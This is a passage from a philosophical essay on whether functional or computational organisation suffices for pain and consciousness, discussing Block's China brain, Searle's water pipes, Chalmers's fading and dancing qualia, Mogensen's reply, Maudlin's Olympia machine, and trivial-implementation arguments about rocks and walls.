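In a talk at MIT in 1974, Lawrence Davis imagined a system of telephone lines and offices full of clerks, built to fit an arbitrary functionalist theory of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett's description of the talk. The system has an office for each type of nerve fibre or brainstem network that the theory mentions, and the whole thing might be a giant robot with the clerks inside it. Once the clerks have made the right calls, the system meets every condition that the theory sets for pain. A functionalist then has to say that the robot is in real pain, although the clerks who cause it may be quite "disinterested and businesslike".

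Ned Block's "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) describes the best-known example that uses people. Every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers. At a set time, the citizens who serve as inputs call the people on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the people on their own list. The lists are arranged so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern matters. Block asked whether the population of China could plausibly be in pain collectively while no individual felt any.

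### Reports from the members

In Harnad's view, the report of the toothache program's operator carried so much weight because he was himself a system that ran the program. No citizen of China runs the program himself. Each can truthfully say that he isn't in pain, but he has only answered the phone and made some calls, which no functionalist thinks is enough for pain, so a billion such reports are no better as evidence than one.

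The four steps therefore work differently for a crowd. Hand execution holds only for the crowd as a whole. Absence holds for every member, but each carries out so little of the pattern that his lack of pain is unsurprising. The transfer step, from the members to the whole, is weaker than in the room, because Searle's operator could at least internalise the system, whereas the population of China isn't inside any of its citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Copeland as saying of a similar case, a gym full of people, that the fallacy of moving from part to whole is "even more glaring here".

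Block doesn't need that inference. He can ask directly whether a nation of people making phone calls feels pain, and expect most of us to answer that it doesn't. Testing a theory against such a judgement is legitimate, but it is a different argument from the Chinese Room and closer to Leibniz's mill, where the visitor also judges the parts from outside. If a functionalist replies that the nation does feel pain, or that he has no idea, Block can't cite an operator's report as evidence against him.

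A single citizen could give such a report if he did everybody's job. He would then be in the same position as the operator who memorised the program, and his report would leave open whether some other subject had the pain (as in the virtual mind reply).

### Searle's water pipes

In 1980 people at Berkeley and MIT suggested to Searle that a better program than Schank's kind would simulate the actual sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she understood a story and answered questions about it. Searle answered the suggestion, though he found it odd coming from supporters of strong AI, because he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that one can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works.

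Searle imagined a man in charge of an elaborate set of water pipes. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to turn on and off. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in a Chinese speaker's brain. After all the right valves have opened, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

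For pain, the pipes would copy the synapses of someone with a toothache. The man would again report that his teeth felt fine, but this would be much weaker evidence that the system feels no pain than his earlier report was, because he turns the valves the book specifies and the flow of water carries out much of the rest of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Searle's own failure to understand is no longer the whole basis for claiming that the system doesn't understand. The claim also relies on our feeling that waterworks aren't the sort of thing that understands, and Block's case relies on a similar feeling.

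Searle considers the view that the man and the water pipes together have the mental state. He replies that the man could in principle internalise "the formal structure of the water pipes" and do all the firings in his imagination. Whether this reply works depends on what is supposed to be enough for the mental state.

If carrying out the right formal steps is enough, then the man who imagines the firings meets that condition, and he is again a single operator who can report that he feels nothing. But then the pipes no longer matter, because the imagined firings are just a much longer program for him to memorise. The argument is therefore exactly as strong as it was for the toothache program.

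Suppose instead that the functionalist cares about physical organisation, with a great many parts that act on one another as synapses do. A man who has memorised the layout of the pipes has one train of thought, in which he concludes that a valve is open because he remembers a rule about the valve before it. It depends on how memory works whether his memories of the valves affect one another in the same pattern as the valves did, and Searle doesn't discuss this. Memorising a ledger seems to preserve everything important about it, since the operator only ever used it by reading it. It is much less clear that memorising the pipes preserves everything a functionalist cares about.

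Searle also concludes that the brain's formal properties can't be what gives it the power to produce mental states, because, he says, the pipes have all of those properties without that power. This would follow if we knew that the pipes had no mental states. But someone who accepts the brain simulator reply thinks they do, and the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show otherwise.

### Can we trust the intuition?

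Block's nation and Searle's pipes both rely on the intuition that the whole feels nothing. Chalmers (1995) replies in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that it seems just as incredible that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, and yet they do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly argues that Searle's reasoning about the pipes would show that brains can't understand anything either, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

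In a 1984 thought experiment, Cole imagined that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of its own activity, in which it receives chemicals from its neighbours, fires, and releases chemicals onto other neurons. If someone told these neurons that together they were producing a man who understood English, they would find the idea far-fetched. They might think only in Chinese and object that none of them knew a word of English. They would be wrong, because Cole does understand English.

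Cole's case works well because the neurons have all the evidence that Zarubin's delegates had, and we know that the neurons' conclusion is false. The case shows that the members of a system are in a bad position to judge what the whole system can feel or understand, and we onlookers aren't obviously in a better one. It doesn't show that China would be in pain.

In the Churchlands' luminous room, a man waves a magnet in the dark and sees no light, even though he is making the same kind of waves that light consists of. In Maxwell's theory, a changing magnetic field produces an electric field and a changing electric field produces a magnetic one, so a disturbance in either spreads outwards as a wave at the speed of light. The wave has the same frequency as the shaking. If the man waves the magnet three times a second, his waves oscillate three times a second and are about 100,000 kilometres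 long. The human eye can't detect them because it responds only to waves that oscillate roughly 400 to 800 trillion times a second. They are also extremely weak, because the power that a shaken magnet radiates rises with the fourth power of the frequency.

The luminous room comparison suits Block's nation better than it suited the operator with the toothache program, who was reporting his own feelings. Like the man in the dark room, we are observing the nation from outside and could easily miss something. But physicists had other evidence for Maxwell's theory, including the match between the wave speed it predicted and the measured speed of light, so they had a reason to trust the theory over what they could see in a dark room. Functionalists have no comparable result about which systems are in pain, so the luminous room shows only that our intuition *could* be wrong.

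Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, agrees with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. But he thinks the functional description has to be much finer, at something like the level of a network of neurons, a view he calls microfunctionalism. He cites with approval William Lycan, another functionalist, who argues that a system with large functional units can have the right organisation and no feelings, but that this doesn't refute functionalism in general.

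This seems a good answer to Davis, whose offices each do the work of an entire brain structure, and to Dneprov, whose delegates never copied a brain at all. It is a poor answer to Block, because his units are neurons. (A brain has about a hundred neurons for every person in China, so each citizen would have to stand in for many of them.) A functionalist could insist on still smaller units, such as the molecules inside a neuron. But the smaller the units, the less likely it is that anything other than a brain could have the right organisation, and functionalism was attractive largely because the material wasn't meant to matter.

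Block's case might also show less than he thought. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out that it could mean either that no system engineered to compute can be conscious, or only that the parts of a conscious system need a certain spacing and timing. People who find it absurd that a nation linked by telephone could be in pain may be reacting partly to how spread out and slow it is. Their reaction would then be weak evidence about a fast, compact machine with the same organisation.

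### Replacing a brain bit by bit

So far, each side has an intuition and a reason to distrust the other side's intuition. Several philosophers have tried to make progress with thought experiments that start with a system everyone agrees is conscious and change its material a little at a time.

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined integrated circuits gradually replacing the cells of your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. You would probably carry on talking just as you do now. But if Searle is right about what a brain contributes, Pylyshyn wrote, you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it", and your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make.

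Cole puts Searle himself into a case of this kind in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia. A man called Otto has a disease that makes one of his neurons fail, and surgeons install a tiny artificial neuron beside it. Otto doesn't know that Searle controls it by radio from the Chinese Room. When neighbouring neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light goes on in the room. Searle looks up what to do and works some valves and switches, which make the artificial neuron release its chemicals as the healthy one would have. The rest of Otto's nervous system carries on as before. Then the disease spreads, and Searle takes over more and more neurons. Nobody else will notice any difference. Cole asks whether Otto will, and if so, when and why.

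The case of Otto is a stronger objection to the transfer step than any the functionalists have offered so far. Suppose Otto has a toothache on the day of his first operation, and Searle, who is working the switches, does not. Nobody would infer that Otto's toothache had gone, because Otto is plainly a second subject and what Searle feels has nothing to do with him. By the end of the process, Searle does the work of Otto's entire brain. If Searle's lack of a toothache now shows that there isn't one, it must have changed at some point from irrelevant to decisive. A defender of the transfer step should be able to say something about when this happens.

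### Fading qualia

Chalmers developed neuron replacement into an argument about consciousness. He defends a principle of organizational invariance, which says that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists only of how many parts it has, how many states each part can be in, how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of all the parts, and how the outputs depend on the parts. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to fix how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

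He uses the word qualia for the ways that experiences feel. The first argument is against "absent qualia", the idea that a system could have our organisation and no experiences at all, as Block thought of his nation. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as a person with a throbbing headache, and feels nothing.
2. A long series of systems connects the person with Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them have the same organisation.
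3. Because they have the same organisation, they all say and do the same things, including complaining about their heads.
4. Somewhere in the series, either experience disappears suddenly or it fades.
5. It doesn't disappear suddenly.
6. It doesn't fade.

The last three steps can't all be true, so if premises 2 to 6 are right, the supposition is wrong and Robot has a headache. Chalmers means what could happen under the actual laws of nature. He admits that a Robot without feelings involves no contradiction, and says he is offering a plausibility argument rather than a proof.

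He defends premise 5 by arguing that if experience disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron with a chip could end all of a person's experience, and putting the neuron back could restore it. If the replacement were done in smaller steps, a few molecules might make the difference. The laws of nature would then contain a kind of abrupt jump that we don't find anywhere else.

Premise 6 is the important one. Chalmers introduces Joe, who is about halfway along the series and very dimly conscious. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and where the original person has a throbbing headache, Joe feels only the mildest twinge. But Joe still says that his head is killing him, and as far as we can tell from his brain's processes, he believes it. He reasons well and is paying attention. Chalmers finds it very implausible that such a person could be completely wrong about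 what he is feeling. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the person's abilities fade too, but Joe's are unchanged.

Chalmers allows that experience might fade by degrees, then argues that there is something wrong with the cases in the middle. He never says that one neuron can't make a difference, so his argument doesn't commit the fallacy that turns a grain of sand into a heap by small steps.

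Chalmers thinks that if the argument works for silicon, it works for other materials too. One could replace the neurons with tiny people, or with people of normal size who have radio links to the body, and the result would be very like Block's nation. The people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person did all the work. That person would be in Searle's position, shuffling marks on paper. Chalmers says the system would still have experiences as long as the marks preserved the brain's causal organisation, though the person moving them wouldn't share those experiences.

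The argument thus provides a reason, missing from Cole's conditional arguments, to think that there would sometimes be a second subject.

### Searle's patient goes blind

Searle discussed neuron replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes. He imagines that doctors are putting silicon into your brain and your conscious experience is shrinking, with no effect on your behaviour. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind. Instead you hear your own voice say, out of your control, "I see a red object in front of me." In the end your experience shrinks to nothing and your body carries on as if you were well. (He also considers the possibility that the silicon would slowly paralyse you, but then it hasn't copied your organisation.)

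On this account, the patient knows he is going blind but can't say so. Because he isn't mistaken about his experience, the account would avoid Chalmers's objection to Joe.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this knowledge. His remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would have if the others had not been replaced. In an ordinary brain, that activity goes with thinking "nice basketball game", but here it would have to go with horror at being trapped in one's own body. The silicon could hardly support the horror, since Searle thinks it supports no thoughts at all. The patient would then have new thoughts without any corresponding difference in what any part of his brain was doing. Chalmers thinks only a very strong kind of dualist should accept this, and he seems right. The result is especially awkward for Searle, who holds that brains cause minds.

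Searle could instead have said that, as the silicon spreads, the patient might lose his beliefs about his vision along with the vision. This would fit better with Searle's view that intentionality depends on consciousness. The patient's words would become noises, as Pylyshyn said, so they couldn't be mistaken. But this only partly helps. Joe still feels a twinge, and he would have to think clearly about other things yet be unable to form any belief about the twinge while his mouth produces complaints of agony, which is nearly as strange as his being wrong about it.

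### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might be different from ours. It could see blue where we see red and still call it "red", as all of us do. Fading wouldn't rule this out, since the systems in the middle could have colours in between without being wrong about how vivid they were. Chalmers therefore has a second argument:

1. Suppose that a person sees red and a silicon system with the same organisation sees blue.
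2. Connect them with a series of systems, as before. Red and blue are so different that two systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences although they differ in no more than a tenth of their parts.
3. Take the silicon circuit that makes up this difference, install a copy in the first of the two systems as a backup, and add a switch between the copy and the original neurons.
4. With the switch one way, the first system has its usual experience. With the switch the other way, it is practically the same as the second system and has the second system's experience.
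5. Since both circuits do the same job, nothing in the person's thinking or behaviour changes when the switch moves.

Someone could therefore flip the switch back and forth, and the apple on the desk would look red, then blue, then red again to the person staring at it, who would notice no change. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than the case of Joe. The same set-up works against absent qualia. A severe toothache would fade to a twinge and return several times a minute, while the sufferer complained steadily.

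The switch replaces a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, one might say that it created a new person with no earlier experience to compare with his own. The argument depends on noticeable differences, so it doesn't rule out very slight ones, such as between one dark red and another. It also can't directly compare two systems that run at very different speeds, because a circuit from one wouldn't work in the other. Chalmers would slow one of them down first. Experience could then differ only if the change of speed altered it, and he thinks it arbitrary that speed should do this when nothing else does.

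Chalmers says that if we carried out the experiment, the person would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. The report looks like very poor evidence, because the two circuits do the same job and the person would report a constant red whether or not his experience was changing. The argument has to rest instead on the principle that people can notice large changes in their experience when they are paying attention.

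That principle is very plausible for ordinary changes, but noticing a change involves memory. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the person has to compare it with how it looked a moment ago, and recalling that may use the circuit that has just been switched. If so, the remembered apple would be blue too. This makes the failure to notice less mysterious, though it doesn't make dancing qualia likely. In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the more convincing of his two arguments. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers now thinks fading qualia is the stronger one.

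### Is Joe really mistaken?

One objection to the fading argument is that Joe isn't as healthy as Chalmers says. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's processes work as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports that Block replied in 2023 that if Joe mistakes a twinge for agony, his introspection is failing badly, which is a good reason to call him impaired. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe has the same functional organisation as a healthy person, but the two sides disagree about whether functional organisation determines everything that matters about a mind.

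Block has a point, but I don't think it defeats the argument. Even without the word "healthy", it seems odd that a conscious person who can think clearly about everything else would be so wrong about his own pain. Mogensen, who rejects the argument for other reasons, says he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair it on this point.

Mogensen's own objection is that experience could go away without either fading or suddenly disappearing. He supposes that a certain experience simply *is* a certain pattern of activity across the brain, as water is H2O. When the surgeons replace neurons with chips, the pattern stays the same, but it may no longer count as *brain* activity. Whether it does is a vague matter, since there is no exact amount of nerve tissue that a brain must contain. Mogensen compares a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold.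 At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original headache, and definitely false that he has a milder one. He therefore isn't a conscious person who mistakes a twinge for agony. It is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all, and we have no experience of such cases from which to judge how accurate his reports should be.

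This defence works only if consciousness has borderline cases. Many philosophers deny that it does, and Mogensen lists Searle among them, so Searle couldn't easily use the defence. It is hard to imagine there being no fact about whether someone is in agony. But Mogensen points out that we descend from single-celled organisms through a very long series of small changes, and that it is also hard to believe in a sharp line between the last ancestor without experiences and the first with them.

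Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. Mogensen offers them a different comparison. Someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter until there is no sentence on the page, but the socks it describes never get any paler. An experience might likewise present the same vivid scene until whatever carries it has decayed too far to present anything. The experience would then disappear suddenly, but this would not be very mysterious.

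Mogensen also has to assume that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only as parts of a whole. Otherwise, if the surgeons started with the neurons for vision, as more or less happens with Searle's patient, one would expect the patient to go blind without noticing, but still hear and smell. Chalmers finds this kind of error implausible. Under Mogensen's assumption, a brain with silicon in its visual areas has the whole experience, has none of it, or is a borderline case.

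This view, called holism, is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. On the main alternative, activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. People with nothing wrong with them might then have experiences they can't report, which would undermine what Chalmers says about Joe in another way.

Mogensen's objection lets someone who already believes that experience requires a brain keep that belief without accepting any absurd cases, but none of this shows that Robot feels nothing. A functionalist will still ask why it matters that the pattern is in nerve tissue when silicon does the same job.

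### Copying a neuron in another material

All the replacement arguments assume that something else can do a neuron's job. The chip has to respond to electrical signals and chemicals, and produce both, whenever the neuron would have. Chalmers replies to those who doubt that silicon could do this that, if it couldn't, no silicon system would have our organisation, and his principle applies only to systems that do.

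That is a fair defence of the principle, but it makes the principle much less useful for judging machines, because it could be true and still apply to nothing except brains. Mogensen mentions the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with this possibility, and Campero and colleagues collect some reasons for taking it seriously. The exact timing of a neuron's signals may matter as well as their rate, for smell among other things. Critics of the neuron doctrine think that the firing of neurons is only part of the brain activity that consciousness depends on. Some equations also have solutions that an analogue device can produce but a digital computer can't compute, though nobody knows whether brains use anything like this.

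A chip wouldn't have to copy a neuron perfectly, however. Brains are noisy, and people's minds survive the loss of some neurons. If a chip's errors were smaller than the ordinary variation in a living neuron, they would be unlikely to affect whether the person had a headache. Copying seems more doubtful for a whole brain than for a single neuron, because small errors can add up and a chip might have to copy much more than firing.

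They are even more serious for Chalmers's last step, from a crowd to one person with paper. Campero and colleagues observe that a serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can compute the same functions as a parallel one but can't use the same methods. A billion people on the telephone can act simultaneously, as neurons do, but a single operator has to update his records one after another, with a long wait between one state of the whole brain and the next. If he kept the old and new states in separate columns, every record at the end of a round would depend on the previous round in the right way. Whether this counts as the same organisation depends on how much of what happens *during* a round is part of that organisation, which Chalmers's definition leaves unclear.

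The argument starts from a conscious brain and concludes only that anything with the same fine-grained organisation has the same experiences. A program can give the right answers without having that organisation, and the toothache program, with its map of the body and its list of goals, almost certainly doesn't have it. Someone can therefore accept everything Chalmers says about Joe and still agree with Searle that nobody has a toothache when the operator runs that program.

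## A machine that only replays a computation

Chalmers's definition of functional organisation covers both what a system's parts do and what they would have done if the inputs had been different. Even if Robot matches the series of brain states that a person with a headache goes through, it has the same organisation only if the two would also have matched had someone offered them an aspirin or shouted "Fire!" Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used this difference between what happens and what would have happened to argue against every computational theory of consciousness.

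Maudlin asks how little a machine could physically do while still running a program. His argument doesn't depend on an operator who reports that nothing hurts, or on our judgment about whether a strange machine could be in pain. He calls the second tactic "the ploy of funny instantiation" and rejects it. Like Chalmers, he gives such intuitions no weight, because consciousness in a brain is just as hard to understand.

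### Odd and even

For example, a simple machine reads a row of 1s and 0s from left to right and keeps track of whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the row 1011, its states are even, odd, odd, even, odd.

Suppose someone records this run and builds a replayer, a wheel with five positions labelled even, odd, odd, even and odd. The wheel turns one position each time a digit goes past, whatever the digit is. On 1011 it goes through the same states as the original machine, but on 1001 it enters the wrong state at the third digit.

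| | Start | After 1st digit | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine on 1011 | even | odd | odd | even | odd |
| Parity machine on 1001 | even | odd | odd | odd | even |
| Replayer on either row | even | odd | odd | even | odd |

The replayer always ends on "odd", so its final answer is right for the half of the sixteen possible four-digit rows that contain an odd number of 1s. Its states are right at every step only for 1011. Even then, it would be strange to say the wheel keeps track of anything. It reaches "odd" after the first digit because that is the next label, and it would have done so even if the digit had been a 0.

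A correction device can fix the mistakes. The builder puts a detector beside each digit that reacts only if the digit differs from the one in the recording. Each detector has a complete parity machine behind it, switched off and set to the state that the wheel shows just before that digit. A detector that reacts stops the wheel and starts its parity machine. On 1001, the first two digits match the recording. The third doesn't, so its detector starts a parity machine in "odd". That machine stays in "odd" after the 0 and moves to "even" after the final 1.

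The improved machine gives the right states for every row of four digits. If that is enough to run the parity program on such rows, the machine runs it on 1011 as well. But on 1011 no detector reacts and all four parity machines stay off. Only the wheel turns, just as it did before. The unused devices would therefore have turned a replay of a computation into a genuine computation without changing anything that happens during the run.

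A machine may compute parity partly because of what it would do with other digits, just as a glass is fragile because of what would happen if someone dropped it. This is not a problem for parity, but it matters more if running the program is supposed to be enough for a machine to feel a toothache.

### Olympia

Maudlin shows how to do the same thing to any program that someone claims is enough for a toothache. He starts with Klara, a Turing machine that runs the program in the ordinary way. A Turing machine reads and changes symbols on a tape one at a time, following a table that gives, for each internal state and symbol, what to write, where to move and which state to go into next. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. The machine itself can be made of anything, and Maudlin imagines clockwork, possibly as large as the solar system.

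Klara makes one particular run from one particular starting tape, and according to the computational theory there is a toothache while it lasts. Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, which he names after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*:

1. He rearranges the troughs so that they stand in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds a second trough in the right place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
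2. An arm travels along the row and does to each trough whatever Klara did. It pours in water from a hose, knocks out the drain plug or leaves the trough alone. The arm is like the wheel of the replayer, since it would do the same things whatever the troughs contained.
3. Each trough has a float, which a latch holds at the water level that Klara found there. The arm releases the latch when it arrives. If the level is the same as in Klara's run, the float stays still. Otherwise it rises or falls.
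4. A chain connects each float to its own copy of Klara, which a block of wood between the gears keeps frozen in the state Klara was in at that point. If the float moves, it pulls out the block. The copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm.

Olympia will now do what Klara would have done, whatever the troughs contain at the start. But if they start with the same contents as in Klara's run, the arm only moves from left to right, filling and emptying troughs and releasing latches. The copies of Klara never move, and their chains hang slack.

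Maudlin requires the machine's states to be real physical conditions and the changes between them to be physical events, so his result doesn't depend on a devious description of the machine. This requirement rules out, for example, saying that a rock on a table passes from one state to another because it lies there from 12:00 to 12:01 and then from 12:01 to 12:02.

### Three claims that conflict

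The argument against the computational theory uses three claims:

1. Sufficiency: anything that runs this program on this tape has a toothache while it does so.
2. Non-triviality: nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
3. Present activity: what a system experiences over a stretch of time depends only on the physical activity in it during that time.

Olympia runs the program, so by the first claim it has a toothache. If we removed the copies of Klara, the arm would move exactly as before, so by the third claim there would still be a toothache. But the arm alone does not respond to what is in the troughs and isn't computing anything, so by the second claim there would be no toothache. At least one of the three claims is therefore false.

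A computationalist can't give up the first claim. Without the second, a system could have a toothache without doing any interesting computation, so toothaches would hardly consist in computation. The only claim left to give up is the one about present activity, which Maudlin calls the supervenience thesis.

He supports it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, and stimulating part of the brain produces an experience at the time of the stimulation. It is also hard to see how an object could affect what a system feels without interacting with the system.

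Maudlin illustrates this with two changes to Olympia. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy of Klara, touching nothing. If a copy were released, it would jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program and should no longer have a toothache. In the second, Olympia repeats the run many times while the chains slowly rust. Olympia should have a toothache on each run until the chains become so weak that they would snap if pulled, and none after that, even though nothing has ever pulled a chain.

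A computationalist might say that the physical activity does differ in these cases because different things would have happened. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. A ball launched the same way every time always takes the same path. Removing some pins that it never touches changes what would happen to a ball launched differently, but not this ball's movement or the physicist's explanation of it. He seems right that what goes on in the machine is the same with or without those pins.

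Maudlin offered a second subject as an answer to Searle, but it does not help against Olympia. Whether the toothache is supposed to belong to the machine, to a larger system or to a virtual mind, it would come and go with pieces of metal that touch nothing. The argument also does not need a person to run the program by hand, so it does not need the transfer step either.

Maudlin relies on the claim about present activity instead of the operator's report. His conclusion also differs slightly from Searle's. The operator was meant to be a clear case of the program running without any pain, but Maudlin never has to say whether Olympia is in pain, and he doesn't deny that Klara might be. He concludes only that if one of them has a toothache, running the program can't be what makes it so.

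### Does pain depend only on what is happening now?

Functionalists have a reason to reject the claim about present activity. Pain's causal role includes what pain would cause in other circumstances as well as what it actually causes. Someone with a toothache and no aspirin would still take one if it were available. If this disposition is part of what makes the state pain, then being in pain depends partly on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise.

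Maudlin answers that toothaches are events, complete while they last, and not capacities. He admits that intelligence and understanding are more like capacities, since whether someone understands Chinese today depends on how she would answer questions nobody has asked. He still thinks the problem arises for them, because Olympia would solve a problem intelligently when the metal is absent and stupidly when it is present, using exactly the same steps both times.

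That result seems easier to accept than a toothache that comes and goes with the metal. A pupil who has memorized one proof may write down the same lines as a pupil who could have proved other theorems too, but we would say that only the second understands geometry. (The comparison isn't exact, because different things presumably happen in their heads.) Maudlin's argument is therefore stronger for consciousness than for understanding.

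The functionalist's answer is harder to accept when we apply it to brains. Maudlin imagines researchers who record the firing of every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find that the recordings match exactly. They would infer that the person had the same experience both times. But between the recordings, a connection that played no part in the activity had been cut. Maudlin says a computationalist must allow that the person may have been conscious the first time but not the second.

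This overstates the problem, since many programs might be enough for the same experience, and a brain with one connection fewer might run another of them. That reply would be harder to make if surgeons had cut *every* connection that the activity didn't use, though most people would probably still expect the same experience. But each neuron's firing in that brain would still help cause the next, whereas the wheel in the parity example goes to "odd" without any help from the digits.

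Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, bases a reply on this difference. He argues that a system computes something only if the input is an active cause of its activity. On 1011, the first 1 doesn't cause the wheel to move to "odd", so the improved parity machine isn't computing parity on that row, whatever it would do with other rows. Likewise, the water in the troughs doesn't cause the arm's movements, so Olympia isn't running the toothache program and the sufficiency claim doesn't apply to it.

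This reply is attractive because it identifies what seemed wrong with the replayer. But someone could alter the wheel so that it advances only when a digit matches the recording. The digits would then cause every step, and the wheel would work like a combination lock set to 1011. It would compute whether the digits were the right ones, but not their parity. Whether the whole device ran the parity program would still depend on the backup machines. Barnes's condition would therefore need a further requirement on *how* the input causes each step.

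Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, suggests a different account of what it is to carry out a computation. He describes the problem as a mismatch between consciousness, which depends on activity, and computation, which depends on structure. He proposes that the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that performs it. On this account, a system can carry out a program on some inputs even if it couldn't handle others.

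The original parity machine shows why this is plausible. It has four rules, two for each state, but on 1011 it uses only three, because it never reads a 0 while it is in "even". Suppose the part responsible for the fourth rule breaks. The machine would fail at once on 0011, but on 1011 every part it uses would still respond correctly to the right digit. It seems natural to say that it still computes parity on that row. If so, the computation doesn't require the unused part, and the unused machines behind the replayer presumably can't make up for what the wheel lacks.

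Valerie Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin makes a related mistake by confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. If an experience goes with the computations a system actually carries out, it needn't depend on branches of the algorithm that the system never reaches.

These replies can save a computational theory of consciousness, but they give up the idea that the table of rules alone determines whether a machine is conscious. Klara and Olympia follow the same table on every possible tape, yet on the recorded run only Klara would count as carrying out the relevant computation. This is close to what Maudlin wanted to show. He allows that the right computational structure may be necessary for consciousness, and that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious. He insists only that a theory must also account for the causal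 process that produces the behaviour. A computationalist could reply that "running a program" always included this process, which would make the disagreement partly about words.

### Rocks, buckets and walls

Almost anything would run any program if computationalists avoided Olympia by dropping the requirement about other inputs entirely. Ian Hinckfuss gave an early example in the 1970s, a bucket of water standing in the sun. Oron Shagrir explains in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that one could group the water's states so that the bucket implements the functional organisation of a human being.

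Hilary Putnam, who had helped found functionalism, gave a general argument of this kind in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. If we define "even" as being in the first or fourth of its states over five successive minutes, and "odd" as being in the second, third or fifth, the rock goes through the states even, odd, odd, even, odd, as the parity machine did on 1011. We can find any finite series of states in the rock the same way, including the series in a run of the toothache program.

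In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle criticises the view that the brain is a digital computer, which he calls cognitivism and distinguishes from strong AI. He says the wall behind him is running Wordstar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

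Chalmers, Ned Block and the philosopher John Haugeland replied that implementing a program requires a reliable causal structure, which rocks and walls lack. If the third digit had been a 0, the parity machine would have stayed in "odd". Nothing in the rock would have changed, because the rock doesn't respond to digits. We found the right states in the rock only by choosing labels to fit a finished run. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, build this reply into their definition of implementation. They require the match between physical and computational states to hold for all the inputs the computation covers, "not merely along a single realized run".

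Chalmers noticed in 1996 that the requirement is too weak if each state of a program is just a single label. Any system that contains a clock and a dial would then implement every program that has no inputs, because their readings can stand for the states in all the right combinations. He therefore requires a program's state to have many parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A clock and a dial fall far short of this requirement for a program that copies a brain.

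In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers sets out two theses that closely match Searle's sufficiency and explanation claims. If every rock had every computational structure, the first would imply that every rock has a mind, and the second could not explain what is special about brains. Shagrir thinks a smaller problem remains even on the stricter accounts of implementation, since they allow a single system to implement several automata at once. If each automaton were enough for a mind, the computationalist would have to accept several minds in one body.

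### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

Searle granted that a better definition of computation could rule out his example of a wall that runs Wordstar. He thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. He had used the Chinese Room to argue that syntax isn't enough for meaning, and he now argued that a system's physics doesn't determine its syntax. If he is right, a computational theory of pain has a serious problem, because my toothache doesn't depend on how anyone describes my brain.

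We have some choice about the labels. Take an electronic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. If "high" means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If "high" means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device is an OR gate. But no choice of labels makes it an exclusive-OR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. That function gives a 1 for two of the four input combinations, but this gate's output is high for one combination and low for the other three.

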